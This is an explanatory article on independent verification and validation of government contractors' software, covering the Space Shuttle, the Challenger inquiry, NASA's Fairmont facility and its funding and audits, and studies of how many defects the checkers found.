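# Independent verification and validation of contractor work in government programs

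## What independent verification is and why governments pay for it

In independent verification and validation (independent verification for short), an organisation examines a product it did not build. Governments pay for it mainly on spacecraft, weapons, nuclear work and large software systems, where a contractor does the building and a mistake can kill people or destroy something nobody can repair. By the early 1990s the US Defense Department used it on most of its critical projects, according to *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (1993), a study of Space Shuttle software by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

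Governments pay for independent verification because they can't rely on a contractor's own account of its work. The contractor's engineers know the product far better than the agency does, because they designed it, ran most of the tests and wrote the reports, but they also have reasons to declare it finished. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, described the relationship between developers and checkers from inside NASA's software-checking facility in West Virginia. The developer aims to deliver the required system within budget and on schedule, while the checker aims to find errors and risks, and these goals conflict whenever an error takes money or time to fix. Easterbrook noted that developers may even hold back draft documents for fear that the checker will report a long list of faults to the customer.

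The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that tests early in the shuttle program had pointed to a serious flaw in the joints of the solid rocket boosters, and that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not accept what the tests implied. Thiokol's profit at the time depended on specific cost and performance incentives, which NASA replaced only after the accident, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. NASA's managers rejected their own engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable, and they played down the joint problems in briefings as those problems grew. An agency's program office has launch dates to meet and a budget to defend, so it is no more disinterested than the contractor, which is the argument for paying someone outside both to check the work.

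Independent verification usually costs little compared with the loss it might prevent. Easterbrook put the price at a few percent of development cost. For the Shuttle's software, it was about $3.2 million a year, when a single mission cost around $700 million and a replacement orbiter about $2 billion. Early checking can also save money on repairs. Easterbrook cites work by the software engineer Barry Boehm showing that a mistake in the requirements can cost 100 times more to fix once the system is in operation than while engineers are still writing them. These figures don't prove that a given check is worth its fee, since a check saves money only if it finds something new.

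### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a product meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in real conditions, whatever the specification says. Easterbrook describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the correct system.

The loss of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, with a payload worth $500 million, shows the difference between verification and validation. Easterbrook traced the software error mainly to a failure to apply requirements added since Ariane 4, the previous rocket, to every part of the design. Software that still meets Ariane 4's requirements can pass verification line by line but fails validation because it is now flying on a different rocket.

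*The Silent Safety Program Revisited*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1993 study, states that the most common cause of accidents involving software is code that correctly implements unsafe requirements. Spare computers do little to prevent these accidents. During the critical parts of launch and re-entry, four Shuttle computers ran the same flight software and a fifth stood by with a separately written version. Both versions came from the same requirements and algorithms, so the backup could protect the crew from a coding mistake but not from a wrong requirement. Even the protection against coding mistakes was partial, since experiments had shown that programmers working separately often make the same errors.

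*Independent Verification and Validation of Embedded Software*, a practice note from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, includes a further aim that neither definition makes obvious. The aim is to check that software does not perform unintended functions, which a specification does little to help identify.

Verification and validation need different evidence, so the distinction still matters to anyone judging a check, even though many practitioners now treat the two as one activity. Someone with only the contractor's specification and test results can do a fair amount of verification. Validation requires knowledge of the mission and the users, and a willingness to say that the specification is wrong.

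### Three kinds of independence

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has published a standard on verification and validation since 1986. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, came out in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). An annex to the 2004 edition defined independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005). NASA uses the same three in *SWE-141*, its handbook entry on which of its projects must have independent verification.

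Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own analysis and test tools. IEEE allows them to share the developer's compilers, or a simulator too expensive to build twice, if they first test the shared tool for faults that could hide errors in the software.

Managerial independence means the checkers are outside both the development organisation and the program's management. They choose which parts of the system to examine, by what methods and in what order. They send their findings to the developer and the program's managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval.

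Financial independence concerns who controls the checkers' budget, and definitions of it differ. IEEE requires only that the budget lie outside the development organisation, while the National Academies committee wanted it outside the program office as well. Under IEEE's definition, the team that checked the Space Shuttle's flight software could count as financially independent, even though the Shuttle program office paid for the work and could end it. In 1992 the office planned to do so to save $3.2 million, after the team had already shrunk from 40 people to 24. The office's managers agreed that the work had been valuable and effective. *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), a report from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, advised NASA to keep the outside check.

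### What programs give up, and why

Few programs have all three kinds in full. IEEE grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, reporting outside the development effort | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate company, reporting to the integrator that also manages development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
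| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who did the work | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the same reviews as the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory developing the software and another checking it. IEEE associates this form with software whose failure could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or very large financial losses. The modified form suits big programs in which a prime integrator, either the agency or a company it hires, runs the whole development and selects both the builders and the checkers. IEEE rates this form's financial independence as rigorous because the integrator sets aside a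 separate budget. The National Academies committee was more critical because builders and checkers get their direction and money from the same office. The attempt to cut the Shuttle check supports the committee's view.

Programs accept weaker forms to save time as well as money. The Air Force told the committee that the farther a checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the people who can act on them. Documents also change while outsiders study them, so a slow analysis may describe an outdated draft. Outsiders need time to learn the system, too. IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's main flight software, estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand it adequately.

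An internal team avoids most of that delay, but it tends to share the assumptions that kept the developers from seeing the error, and its managers can move its budget to pressing development problems. The committee wrote that any independence in the embedded form comes from the diligence and integrity of the individuals. That may be enough to make sure developers follow their own procedures, but it offers little protection against a mistake the whole group has already agreed on.

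### Insight and oversight

Besides hiring outside checkers, an agency can send its own engineers to follow the contractor's work. The agency's right to watch that work is called insight. In its policy on buying rocket launches, NASA defines insight as gaining knowledge of a contractor's actions through selected metrics and milestones, documents, meetings, reviews and tests. The authority to approve or reject the work is called oversight, which NASA's software handbook describes as more active supervision of a contractor's processes and decisions. The terms sometimes overlap. NASA's launch policy uses "technical oversight" for a mixture of the two, in which the agency formally approves a limited set of items, watches the rest, and keeps the right to object to what it learns.

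Insight into a contractor's work and authority over it are each weak alone. An agency with only insight can foresee a problem but not stop it. If an agency must sign every approval but sees little of the work, it will approve what the contractor chooses to show. Independent verifiers mostly have only insight, so they report their findings and someone else decides what to do.

### How Challenger separated the checkers from the builders

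The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986. Software played no part in the accident, but the inquiry showed how NASA had organised its safety work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised that, in many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned the agency's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center on the evening before launch.

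The reporting lines were part of the explanation. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the same hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety groups answered to the supervisors responsible for preparing the vehicles. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

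NASA's own data showed growing problems with the O-rings, the seals in the joints between booster segments. The joints had one anomaly in the first nine Shuttle flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had some erosion of the seals or gas blowing past them. No one analysed the trend. The commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. But it blamed thin staffing as well as the lack of independence, and the record does not show how much fixing only one of them would have helped.

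The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of its programs, with a head who would report directly to the NASA Administrator. NASA created the office. The commission also recommended that a new Shuttle safety panel report to the Shuttle program manager, but NASA placed the panel under the new safety chief instead. NASA officials told the GAO that this made the panel more independent.

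The commission also asked for an outside audit of NASA's review of the Shuttle's most critical parts. The National Research Council completed that audit in January 1988 and found that the organisations that designed and built the Shuttle's hardware and software also did most of the checking. IBM wrote the flight software, and a second group within IBM performed what NASA called independent validation and verification, with some further checks at Johnson Space Center.

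The National Academies committee considered the process well run and wanted to keep it, and the software had never caused a problem in operation. But the committee doubted whether a second group inside the same company was independent enough, especially since roles at Johnson had blurred. It contrasted the Shuttle with military aircraft, for which a separate organisation handled both certification and software checks. It also pointed to commercial aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on engineers who worked for the manufacturers but answered to the FAA when doing certification work. This is a looser idea of independence than IEEE's, because the manufacturer still pays the engineers.

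The committee recommended that bodies outside the Shuttle program, and outside the NASA centers that developed and operated the vehicle, be responsible for approving the checks. A House committee made a similar recommendation in March 1988. That May, according to the National Research Council, NASA expanded a contract with Intermetrics, a software company, to begin an outside check. This only partly met the recommendations, because Intermetrics worked under the Shuttle program, in a version of the modified arrangement. In 1991 congressional auditors were still urging NASA to put the checkers beyond the program office's control. NASA established its Fairmont facility in 1993.

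The council's 1992 committee also gave a practical reason for using outsiders, besides the suspicion that insiders will go easy on themselves. Each development contractor has an incentive to consider only its own components. IBM wrote the primary flight software and Rockwell the backup, and errors could occur where the two met, which neither company was responsible for checking. The committee admired the consensus among the Shuttle's engineers but also saw a risk that people who want a process to run smoothly may keep their doubts to themselves.

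### Forms of check, and what to ask of them

Outside checks take other forms besides software analysis like that done for the Shuttle. Mission assurance is engineering work meant to show that a rocket or spacecraft is ready to fly. Each of NASA's standing review boards is a panel of outside experts that reviews one project at every major decision point. A tiger team is a temporary group of specialists that an agency sends to find or solve problems in a program or at a site. Site-wide inspections cover a whole plant or laboratory, including its management.

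These checks differ in their methods, but for all of them, as for outside evaluations of AI models, we can ask what the checkers could see, what they caught and what they missed. Checkers depend on artifacts, meaning anything the developer produces that they can examine, from requirements and code to raw test data. Easterbrook thought they would inevitably have less access to the development team than they needed. Their written findings are the obvious measure of what they caught, but an incomplete one. The Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable checking team made developers more careful, and the findings don't include errors that developers avoided. The errors that checkers missed are called escaped defects, which pass every check, reach operation and usually come to light only when something goes wrong.

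Each finding needs a disposition, a recorded decision to fix the problem now, fix it later, accept the risk or reject the finding. In the NASA program Easterbrook described, a disputed finding went from the two teams to their managers, then to the customer's board for approving changes, and if necessary to senior management and safety panels outside the agency. Any of these steps could take months. The checkers often had to explain a detailed technical risk to executives with little or no software experience, while the other side only had to argue that the repair would cost money. Without an advocate inside the customer's organisation, a correct finding could fail at any of these levels.

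## How NASA's Fairmont facility checks software

NASA's main software checkers work at the Katherine Johnson Independent Verification and Validation Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. Agency policy makes the facility the sole provider of independent verification for NASA's software unless NASA approves another provider. The agency's handbook entry SWE-141 determines which projects need the check. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the facility's technical framework, lists what its analysts should establish at each stage of development. Suppose, for example, that a contractor is building a $600 million robotic lander for a mission to Mars.

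### Which projects qualify

In SWE-141, NASA sorts projects mainly by cost and danger. Category 1 includes human spaceflight, projects with a lifetime cost above $1 billion and spacecraft carrying significant amounts of radioactive material. All Category 1 projects need independent verification. Category 2 covers projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, plus some cheaper ones that NASA considers a high priority for reasons such as unproven technology or international partners. A Category 2 project needs independent verification only if its payload is in Class A or B, the classes for which NASA accepts the least risk. The Mars lander falls into Category 2, so it would need verification with a Class B payload, but not with a Class C payload unless a senior official selected it individually.

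NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance used to make those individual selections. The current rule gives the choice to the head of the mission directorate that runs the mission, who is closer to the people whose work needs checking. A directorate head may know better which missions carry unusual risks, but also has to launch them on time and within budget.

The check should start by Key Decision Point A, when NASA decides whether a project is feasible enough to keep funding. If a project doesn't have that milestone, the check should start by the review of its system requirements.

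NASA's central budget may not cover independent checks for every project on the list. If it didn't cover the lander, the lander's managers would have to pay for the work themselves or obtain a formal waiver. If they paid, the office trying to launch the lander would be funding its checkers, as happened with the Space Shuttle.

### How risk sets the depth of the check

The analysts decide how closely to examine each part of a project's software by rating how badly its failure would hurt safety or the mission and how likely it is to contain hidden defects. On the lander, the code that controls the descent engines would rank near the top, while a program that labels stored photographs would rank low and might get no analysis. The analysts revise the ratings as the design changes and they learn more about it. Early ratings depend heavily on the developer's description of the system, so the analysts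 could miss a dangerous connection between two apparently harmless components for some time.

The ratings shape an execution plan, which states what the analysts will examine, by which methods and in how much depth, and what they will leave out because the risk is low or money is short. The plan also specifies the data that the analysts and the project will exchange, and the analysts' rights to see proprietary and classified information. Planners also consider whether the analysts need to log in to the project's document and problem-tracking systems. If the lander uses a supplier's proprietary software, the plan should settle whether the analysts can read the code. Under the framework, managers are to identify any need for security clearances as early as possible, because these take time to obtain.

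The checkers negotiate the plan with the project, and a NASA safety authority must approve it. Negotiation fits poorly with managerial independence, but the checkers need to know when the developer will have work ready for them to schedule their own. Requiring the safety authority's approval offers some protection if a project tries to negotiate the removal of inconvenient checks, provided the authority's officials know the software well enough to notice.

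### From requirements to test results

Before judging the developer's documents, the analysts build their own account of the system, its goals and the conditions in which it will operate. They need this account to validate the lander's software as well as verify it. Throughout, they ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong.

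The framework groups the tasks by objective, so several can run at the same time:

| Subject | What the developer supplies | What the analysts look for |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Operating concept, system architecture, feasibility studies, lists of hazards and security threats | False assumptions, and reused software that doesn't suit the new mission |
| Requirements | System, software and interface requirements | Gaps, contradictions, requirements that nobody could test, and functions that nobody asked for |
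| Design | Software architecture, detailed designs, interface designs | Requirements missing from the design, wrongly derived algorithms, and hazards left uncontrolled |
| Test documents | Test plans, designs, cases and procedures, and details of simulators | Untested requirements, unrealistic simulations, and tests that omit rare or invalid inputs |
| Code and results | Source code, its documentation, and test results | Departures from the design, unwanted behaviour, and unexplained test results |
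| Operation | Operating procedures, user documents, proposed changes, and records of anomalies | Unusable procedures, and changes with side effects elsewhere in the system |

The analysts read requirements as a set, since a goal such as a safe landing depends on many of them. They also trace each requirement down to the code. A requirement that the system shut off its engines at touchdown, for example, must be reflected in the landing software's requirements, design and code. Tracing from the code back to the requirements can reveal code that serves no requirement and may do something unexpected.

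The analysts check the code with tools that examine it without running it, monitor it as it runs, or identify its outside components. SWE-141 extends the check to commercial and open-source software, code that another program generated, and software reused from earlier missions, as some of Ariane 5's was.

In testing, the analysts mostly judge the developer's tests. They check whether the lander's test inputs include extreme, invalid and rare values, and whether the simulator represents real conditions accurately enough. Later they compare the results with the predictions. This is cheaper than repeating every test, but it makes their conclusions depend on the developer's equipment and records.

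The facility can also run some software itself. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* describes the facility's digital twin for Artemis, the program to return astronauts to the Moon. A digital twin is a software replica of a real system. This one can complete a scripted run without human help, and users can trigger aborts and play back the data. Analysts can use a tool like this to try conditions that the developer left out, although a replica may repeat the developer's mistakes if it relies on the same description of the spacecraft.

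A developer can show that software meets a requirement by testing, analysis, demonstration or inspection. According to the framework's revision history, the facility's analysts had concentrated on the requirements that developers planned to test when reviewing test documents, and had overlooked some of the others. In April 2021 the facility added an explicit instruction to examine the coverage of every requirement within the scope of the check, however the developer planned to verify it.

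### When artifacts are late or missing

SWE-141 makes the project responsible for supplying the information the analysts need. This information can arrive late even when the contractor is cooperating, because parts of the software are finished at different times. A Mars lander's cruise software, for example, may be ready long before its descent software. The analysts can then work on the finished part and revise their plan for the rest.

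The checks that the facility's analysts can do depend on which project materials they have. Without software requirements, they can examine the mission concept and the system's hazards, but they have nothing to check the design against. Without source code, they can still examine the design and the test plans. If only the test results are late, they can judge whether the planned tests were sufficient, but not whether the software passed. Analysts following the framework also look for relevant records from earlier missions, which can help them start but describe different spacecraft.

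SWE-141 and the framework give the analysts ways to report missing information, but no direct way to make a contractor hand it over. The analysts can ask for missing artifacts at project meetings and record the gap as a risk to their own work or to the mission. At the project's formal design reviews, they report whether the documents meet the criteria for passing and recommend what should happen next. A contractor that has ignored requests for months may respond when NASA's managers are about to decide whether the project can proceed, but those managers may prefer to keep to the schedule.

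### What happens to a finding

The analysts write up each finding as a technical issue memorandum and rate its severity. Findings rated 1 or 2, the two most serious grades, go through an extra internal review before the project receives them. The review takes time, but a false alarm about the lander's descent software would waste the developer's effort and make the developer more likely to dismiss the next warning.

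The facility then tracks the finding until the project, the facility or both close it. SWE-141 requires the checkers to ensure that the project addresses the defects they identify, but does not give them authority to order a repair. Because a project may close a finding by accepting the risk, the number of closed findings is a poor measure of how many defects the developer has repaired.

If a project manager rejects a serious finding, analysts at the Fairmont facility can appeal to the chief of NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, which the facility belongs to. The chief can suspend any operation or project activity that presents an unacceptable risk. According to NASA, the heads of its other technical authorities don't fully share this power. Suspending work is a drastic response to a disputed software defect, so analysts probably still have to persuade the project to act on most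 findings.

### Projects that never reached the analysts

This work helps only projects that enter the program, and in 2003 NASA's inspector general reported that some had not even received an assessment. *NASA OIG* (2003), published by the news site SpaceRef, reproduces the main text of the audit. NASA had never given the Fairmont facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility's staff tried to make one by contacting NASA's centers and searching the agency's websites, but their list was still incomplete.

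The auditors gave the example of the Fluids and Combustion Facility, a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station that NASA expected to host more than 100 experiments. After they raised the case, the Fairmont facility told the laboratory's manager to carry out the assessment, and the project concluded that it needed independent verification. It would probably have gone without it if the auditors had not asked. The auditors did not connect any failure to the missing list.

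NASA meant its policy on independent verification to cover the whole agency, but the policy had no contractual force at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft, until a new contract took effect in October 2003. The California Institute of Technology runs the laboratory under contract, and the policy applied there only to the extent that the contract required it. The earlier contract did not include the requirement, and the laboratory's own rules did not make project managers assess whether their projects needed independent verification. NASA said that amending that contract would not be prudent or cost-effective, and added the requirement to the next one instead.

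By the next audit, NASA was better at identifying projects to check but could not afford to check them all. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), the chief engineer's office asked every NASA center about software under development and picked the projects that were most likely to fail and whose failure could have the worst consequences. A board chaired by the head of safety then recommended which checks to fund.

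For the 2014 budget year, NASA selected 17 projects and funded 13. The president's budget would have paid for only nine, and Congress added $7.8 million for the other four. One of the 13, a telescope designed to find planets around other stars, received money only to study how much checking it needed. The four unfunded projects were three Earth-observing satellites and a communications satellite called TDRS-L.

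The previous satellite in that series, TDRS-K, had already flown without a full check. These satellites relay data between the ground and NASA's spacecraft in low orbit. In 2009, NASA identified TDRS-K's software as a candidate for independent verification but did not have enough money for it. The project arranged its own extra checks, which were technically independent of the developer but not managerially or financially.

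After TDRS-K launched, its flight software let noise from a gyro, a sensor that helps determine the satellite's orientation, interfere with operations in orbit. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit until ground controllers sent a software change. The NASA Office of Inspector General acknowledged that the Fairmont facility might not have found the defect. But the facility's staff had listed achieving orbit as a high-risk function, and they could have examined the software that controlled the gyro. The case shows that a technically independent check can miss a defect, but a single case can't show whether the lack of managerial and financial independence was the reason.

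The project did not record the fault in its risk database, so other teams with similar gyros could not easily learn from it. No rule required the project to record that its software had not been independently verified. In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, had recommended that NASA formally document its reasons whenever it skipped independent verification. NASA introduced a waiver process that December, but the inspector general found that the process still did not explicitly require those reasons. NASA agreed to correct this by June 2015. Later reviewers can see from a waiver with a written explanation that nobody outside the project has fully checked the software.

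### The building and the staff

In NASA's 1992 budget, Congress required the agency to provide $10 million to West Virginia University for a verification facility. NASA made the grant that January to the university's nonprofit research corporation. The corporation became the owner of the $12 million building when it was finished in 1994, and under the grant it was also supposed to pay the running costs.

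The university had tried to avoid those costs while construction was still under way. In June 1993 a senior university official wrote to two of the state's politicians, Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan, asking them to help get NASA to pay. NASA agreed in July. The auditors could not determine whether either politician had intervened, and they found that NASA had no legal obligation to pay.

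Over the next 20 years NASA paid about $82.8 million to run a building it did not own, almost seven times what the building had cost. The bills included $993,000 for a new roof, of which $145,000 went to a consultant. The corporation also added a 26 percent overhead charge to many purchases, including $2,842 on a $10,930 order of ham for a student event.

In 2013 NASA paid $3.41 million for the original building, where it had about 47 people, and $556,128 to rent two floors next door that held about 144 contractors. The larger figure also covered services such as insurance, mail and office supplies, so the difference in rent alone was smaller. Even so, the NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by moving its civil servants to Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. An extra $7.8 million in 2014 had funded four projects, or about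 $2 million each, so the savings might have paid for roughly one more project a year. NASA also tried to negotiate lower costs, but the university was not interested.

The program's overheads make its software checks vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2013 the program spent $37.5 million, a third of it on facilities and administration. NASA expected to request only $31 million a year from 2015 to 2018, and it projected that these overheads would take 42 percent of the money by 2018. Spending on the checks would fall from $25.5 million in 2014 to $18 million in 2018, while overheads would hardly change.

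In May 2014 the program had 273 workers, of whom 224 were contractors, 44 were civil servants and five worked for the university, so most of the people checking contractors' work for NASA were themselves contractors. SWE-141 excludes any company associated with the developer and any checker with an actual or apparent conflict of interest. But the rule can't remove a company's incentive to please NASA, which will also award the next contract. Civil servants have more job security, but replacing the 224 contractors with them would mean recruiting many people in a specialised field.

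### The proposed cut in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the facility's funding from $43.3 million in 2024 to $13.8 million in 2026. Beard reported the totals in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*, an article for the West Virginia newspaper *The Dominion Post*. NASA planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" both the facility and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates difficult engineering problems across the agency. When the newspaper asked how the cut would affect jobs and functions in Fairmont, NASA gave no details. It said the money would help sustain the facility's missions at lower cost.

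In the early 2010s, the facility spent $12 million to $14 million a year on buildings and administration. If those costs were still similar, the proposed budget would have left very little for examining software. NASA might have cut them since, or could have done so during the restructuring, but the request did not explain how the program would cover the same projects with a third of its former budget. The request assigned most of the remaining money to future missions to the Moon and Mars.

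The request would also have made the facility depend more on funding from the parts of NASA whose software it checks. In 2024, $39.2 million of its money came from NASA's central account for safety and support services, and about 9 percent of the total came from the accounts that fund missions. According to Beard's figures for 2026, the central contribution would have fallen to $9.9 million while the missions' contribution stayed near $4 million, raising the missions' share to about 28 percent. That would have weakened the facility's financial independence even if nobody used the money to influence a finding.

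Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA as a whole. The January 2026 spending law gave the agency $24.438 billion, as *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report* noted, compared with a request of $18.8 billion. It is less clear how much of this went to Fairmont. For 2014, Congress required at least $39.1 million to go to independent verification, but an agency-wide total does not guarantee any amount to one small program.

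The facility has often relied on supporters in Congress, and Senator Shelley Moore Capito and Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia both worked to preserve its funding. On March 16, 2026, Capito toured the site with NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman. Neither mentioned the facility's budget in the statement from Capito's office (2026), but Isaacman said the work there "strengthens NASA's entire mission", and Capito said Isaacman had conveyed the agency's strong commitment to its workforce.

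## How many defects independent software checks catch

Few studies have measured how many defects independent verification finds. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) did so for the Space Shuttle's flight software, comparing the checkers' records from 1988 to mid-1999 with those of the company that wrote the main software. Zelkowitz and Rus worked at the University of Maryland and a Fraunhofer research centre. Part of their funding came from NASA's Fairmont facility, which had managed the Shuttle checks since 1997 and so had an interest in the result.

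### What the checkers found on the Shuttle

NASA released new Shuttle software about once a year. A release could take up to 28 months to build, so several were usually in progress at once, and each changed about 10 percent of the code on average. The checkers opened an issue report whenever they suspected that something was wrong or unclear. They opened 777 in all, and graded each by the harm the problem could do:

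| Severity | Meaning | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could cause loss of control, an explosion or another hazard | 18 |
| 2 | Could prevent the mission from meeting its objectives | 7 |
| 3 | Noticeable to the crew but no threat to safety or the mission, plus graver problems that were very unlikely to occur | 139 |
| 4 | Not noticeable to the crew, such as trivial departures from the requirements and errors in documents | 380 |
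| 5 | Programming style and ease of maintenance | 233 |

Zelkowitz and Rus focused on the 164 issues in the three serious grades. Of these, 64 were judged to need no change, often because a description was incomplete but the software was right. Another 20 concerned the developer's testing, and the developer either ran the missing test or explained that it had already covered the condition. The remaining 80 led to proposed changes to the software. The developer made 25 of these changes at once, and NASA held the other 55 as requests for later releases. The board that controlled the software could still reject or postpone those requests, so the checks may have led to fewer than 80 repairs.

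Of the 80 issues, 13 were in the two highest grades and could have endangered a mission. (Another breakdown in the same paper gives 14.) The checkers raised eight of the 13 while the developer was still working on the requirements or the code. The other five were severity 1 errors in software that the developer had already released to NASA. A release typically spent about another year in testing and preparation before it flew, so there was time to correct them.

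The number of issue reports is only a rough guide to the number of defects. Some reports covered 10 to 20 separate problems, and about a third of all reports concerned documents that did not match the software.

A low severity grade did not always mean a harmless problem, either. When NASA gave the Shuttle new computers in 1989, programmers used some address bits that were reserved for the processor. Running the affected instructions would have sent the computer to unknown memory locations. The checkers wrote five reports about this, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). All five ended up in severity 4 or 5 because the repair involved only documents and the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Intermetrics, which did the checking, also supplied the compiler. That probably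 gave its staff an unusually good understanding of the fault, but it also meant they were checking software that depended on their own company's product.

By mid-1999, 312 of the checkers' issues were still open. The serious issues that had been resolved had taken 284 days on average, and one had taken 3,049. Because any change to working code can introduce a new error, NASA usually left minor problems alone until programmers had to alter the same part of the software for another reason. Two of the open issues, both dating from the early 1990s, were severity 1 and concerned how the main and backup software handled an aborted mission. NASA closed them after Zelkowitz and Rus first analysed the data.

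### The checkers' share of the defects

Zelkowitz and Rus could match 51 of the serious issues to the ten releases that the checkers had fully evaluated. For the same releases, the developer of the main software recorded 1,095 defects that it found itself:

| | Early | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers' serious issues | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| Developer's defects | 886 | 209 | 1,095 |
| Checkers' share of the combined count | 2.6% | 11.4% | 4.5% |

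The developer found far more defects than the checkers did, which is unsurprising given its larger staff. In 1992, IBM had 153 people on the main software and Rockwell had 85 on the backup, while Intermetrics had 24 to check both. The checkers contributed a larger share late in the process, after the developer had removed most of the defects its own methods could find.

Zelkowitz and Rus give higher late-stage figures for some releases, from 15 percent to almost 25 percent. They divide the number of issues the checkers found by the developer's defect count rather than the combined count. Even by this method, the figures for all ten releases together are only 12.9 percent in the late stage and 2.7 percent in the early stage.

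The two sets of records aren't strictly comparable. The table leaves out the checkers' minor issues but appears to include the developer's minor defects, which understates the checkers' share. But about half of the checkers' serious issues led to no change in the software, and counting those overstates it.

The table may also define late defects differently for the checkers and the developer. The checkers' late issues came after a release, but the developer's figures match a NASA measure that counts a defect as early only if someone found it more than 400 days before release. If the developer's late defects include some from those 400 days, the checkers found a larger share of the problems that emerged after release than the table suggests. IBM's own figures support this possibility. It estimated that its checks caught about 80 percent of errors before it built a release and 98 percent before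 the release went to NASA.

A check that finds only a small share of the defects can still be justified if the developer tends to miss those defects. In its 1992 interim report, the National Research Council counted 37 formal error reports that the Shuttle software's checkers had written or prompted in about four years. Twelve concerned severity 1 errors that the rest of the process had not found. Four of the 12 involved the interaction between the main and backup software. One could have shut down all the Shuttle's main engines. If the crew had needed the backup software while aborting a launch, the other three could have destroyed the vehicle and killed them.

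The checkers also found errors that would appear only in unusual conditions. When IBM and Rockwell inspected their code, they paid little attention to what would happen if the crew made a mistake or several parts failed at once. The checkers found seven severity 1 errors in the software's handling of aborted missions. They wrote a formal error report on one. NASA issued waivers for the other six, which means it accepted the risk and flew with those errors.

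These counts are hard to reconcile with the later study, which lists only nine severity 1 issues that led to proposed changes in more than ten years. Zelkowitz and Rus used a different set of records and left out the main engine software, which may explain part of the gap. Depending on the count, the checkers found about one to three errors a year that could have destroyed a Shuttle.

### Whether the checks made the software safer

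Before the outside checks began in 1988, Shuttle missions flew with nine severity 1 errors in their software. From then until mid-1999 they flew with one, in code that never ran. The number of these errors in released software, whether or not it flew, fell from 14 to three. Zelkowitz and Rus regard this as evidence that the checks worked.

The National Research Council counted eight of the earlier errors, not nine, and reported that no flight had ever encountered one. Twelve less severe errors did occur in flight. Three threatened the mission, and crews and controllers worked around the other nine. The record shows that the number of hidden hazards on board fell, but it can't show that the checks prevented a disaster.

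NASA and IBM were also making other changes. Whenever someone found an error in the main software, IBM searched the rest of the code for similar ones and, where appropriate, changed its earlier reviews to catch that kind of error. After its reviewers overlooked three severity 1 errors, IBM required them to look explicitly for the same types of problem. These changes would have reduced errors over time even if NASA had never hired outside checkers.

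After the Challenger accident, NASA's software releases in 1987 and 1988 included safety changes and a way for the crew to bail out. Later releases improved the software for aborted launches. These changes may have removed some hazards, but programmers could also have introduced new errors while making them. The releases of 1990 and 1991 changed 4.7 percent and 5.4 percent of the code, more than any other release since 1983.

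Time also affects the comparison, because engineers had more years to find errors in the older software and the checkers were looking for them too. Zelkowitz and Rus traced 22 issues of severity 1 or 2 to particular releases, and 10 of these were in code written before the checks began. Some of the nine earlier errors may therefore be on record only because the checkers later found them. More recent releases may have contained errors that nobody had yet had time to find.

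NASA also tracked the proportion of defects that developers found early. It was 71 and 73 percent in the first two releases after the checks began and 86 and 87 percent in the last two, but it didn't rise steadily. It reached 92 percent in the fifth release and fell to 77 percent two releases later. The percentages are almost the same for the developer's own defects alone, so they measure how early the developer found its mistakes. The checkers may have encouraged the developer to be more careful, but the figures don't separate that effect from the effect of IBM's other improvements.

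The checkers also did not work separately from the developer. Zelkowitz and Rus explain in an earlier paper, *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, that the checkers, like the Fairmont facility's analysts, mostly evaluated the results of the developer's tests and seldom ran their own. An error in the developer's simulator could therefore have misled both the developer and the checkers.

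In 1992, NASA cut the number of software functions covered by the checks from 15 to six. It kept the checks most likely to matter, including those on the most dangerous phases of flight, such as ascent and re-entry. Severity 1 errors did not become common again, which might suggest that the checks on the other nine functions had added little to safety.

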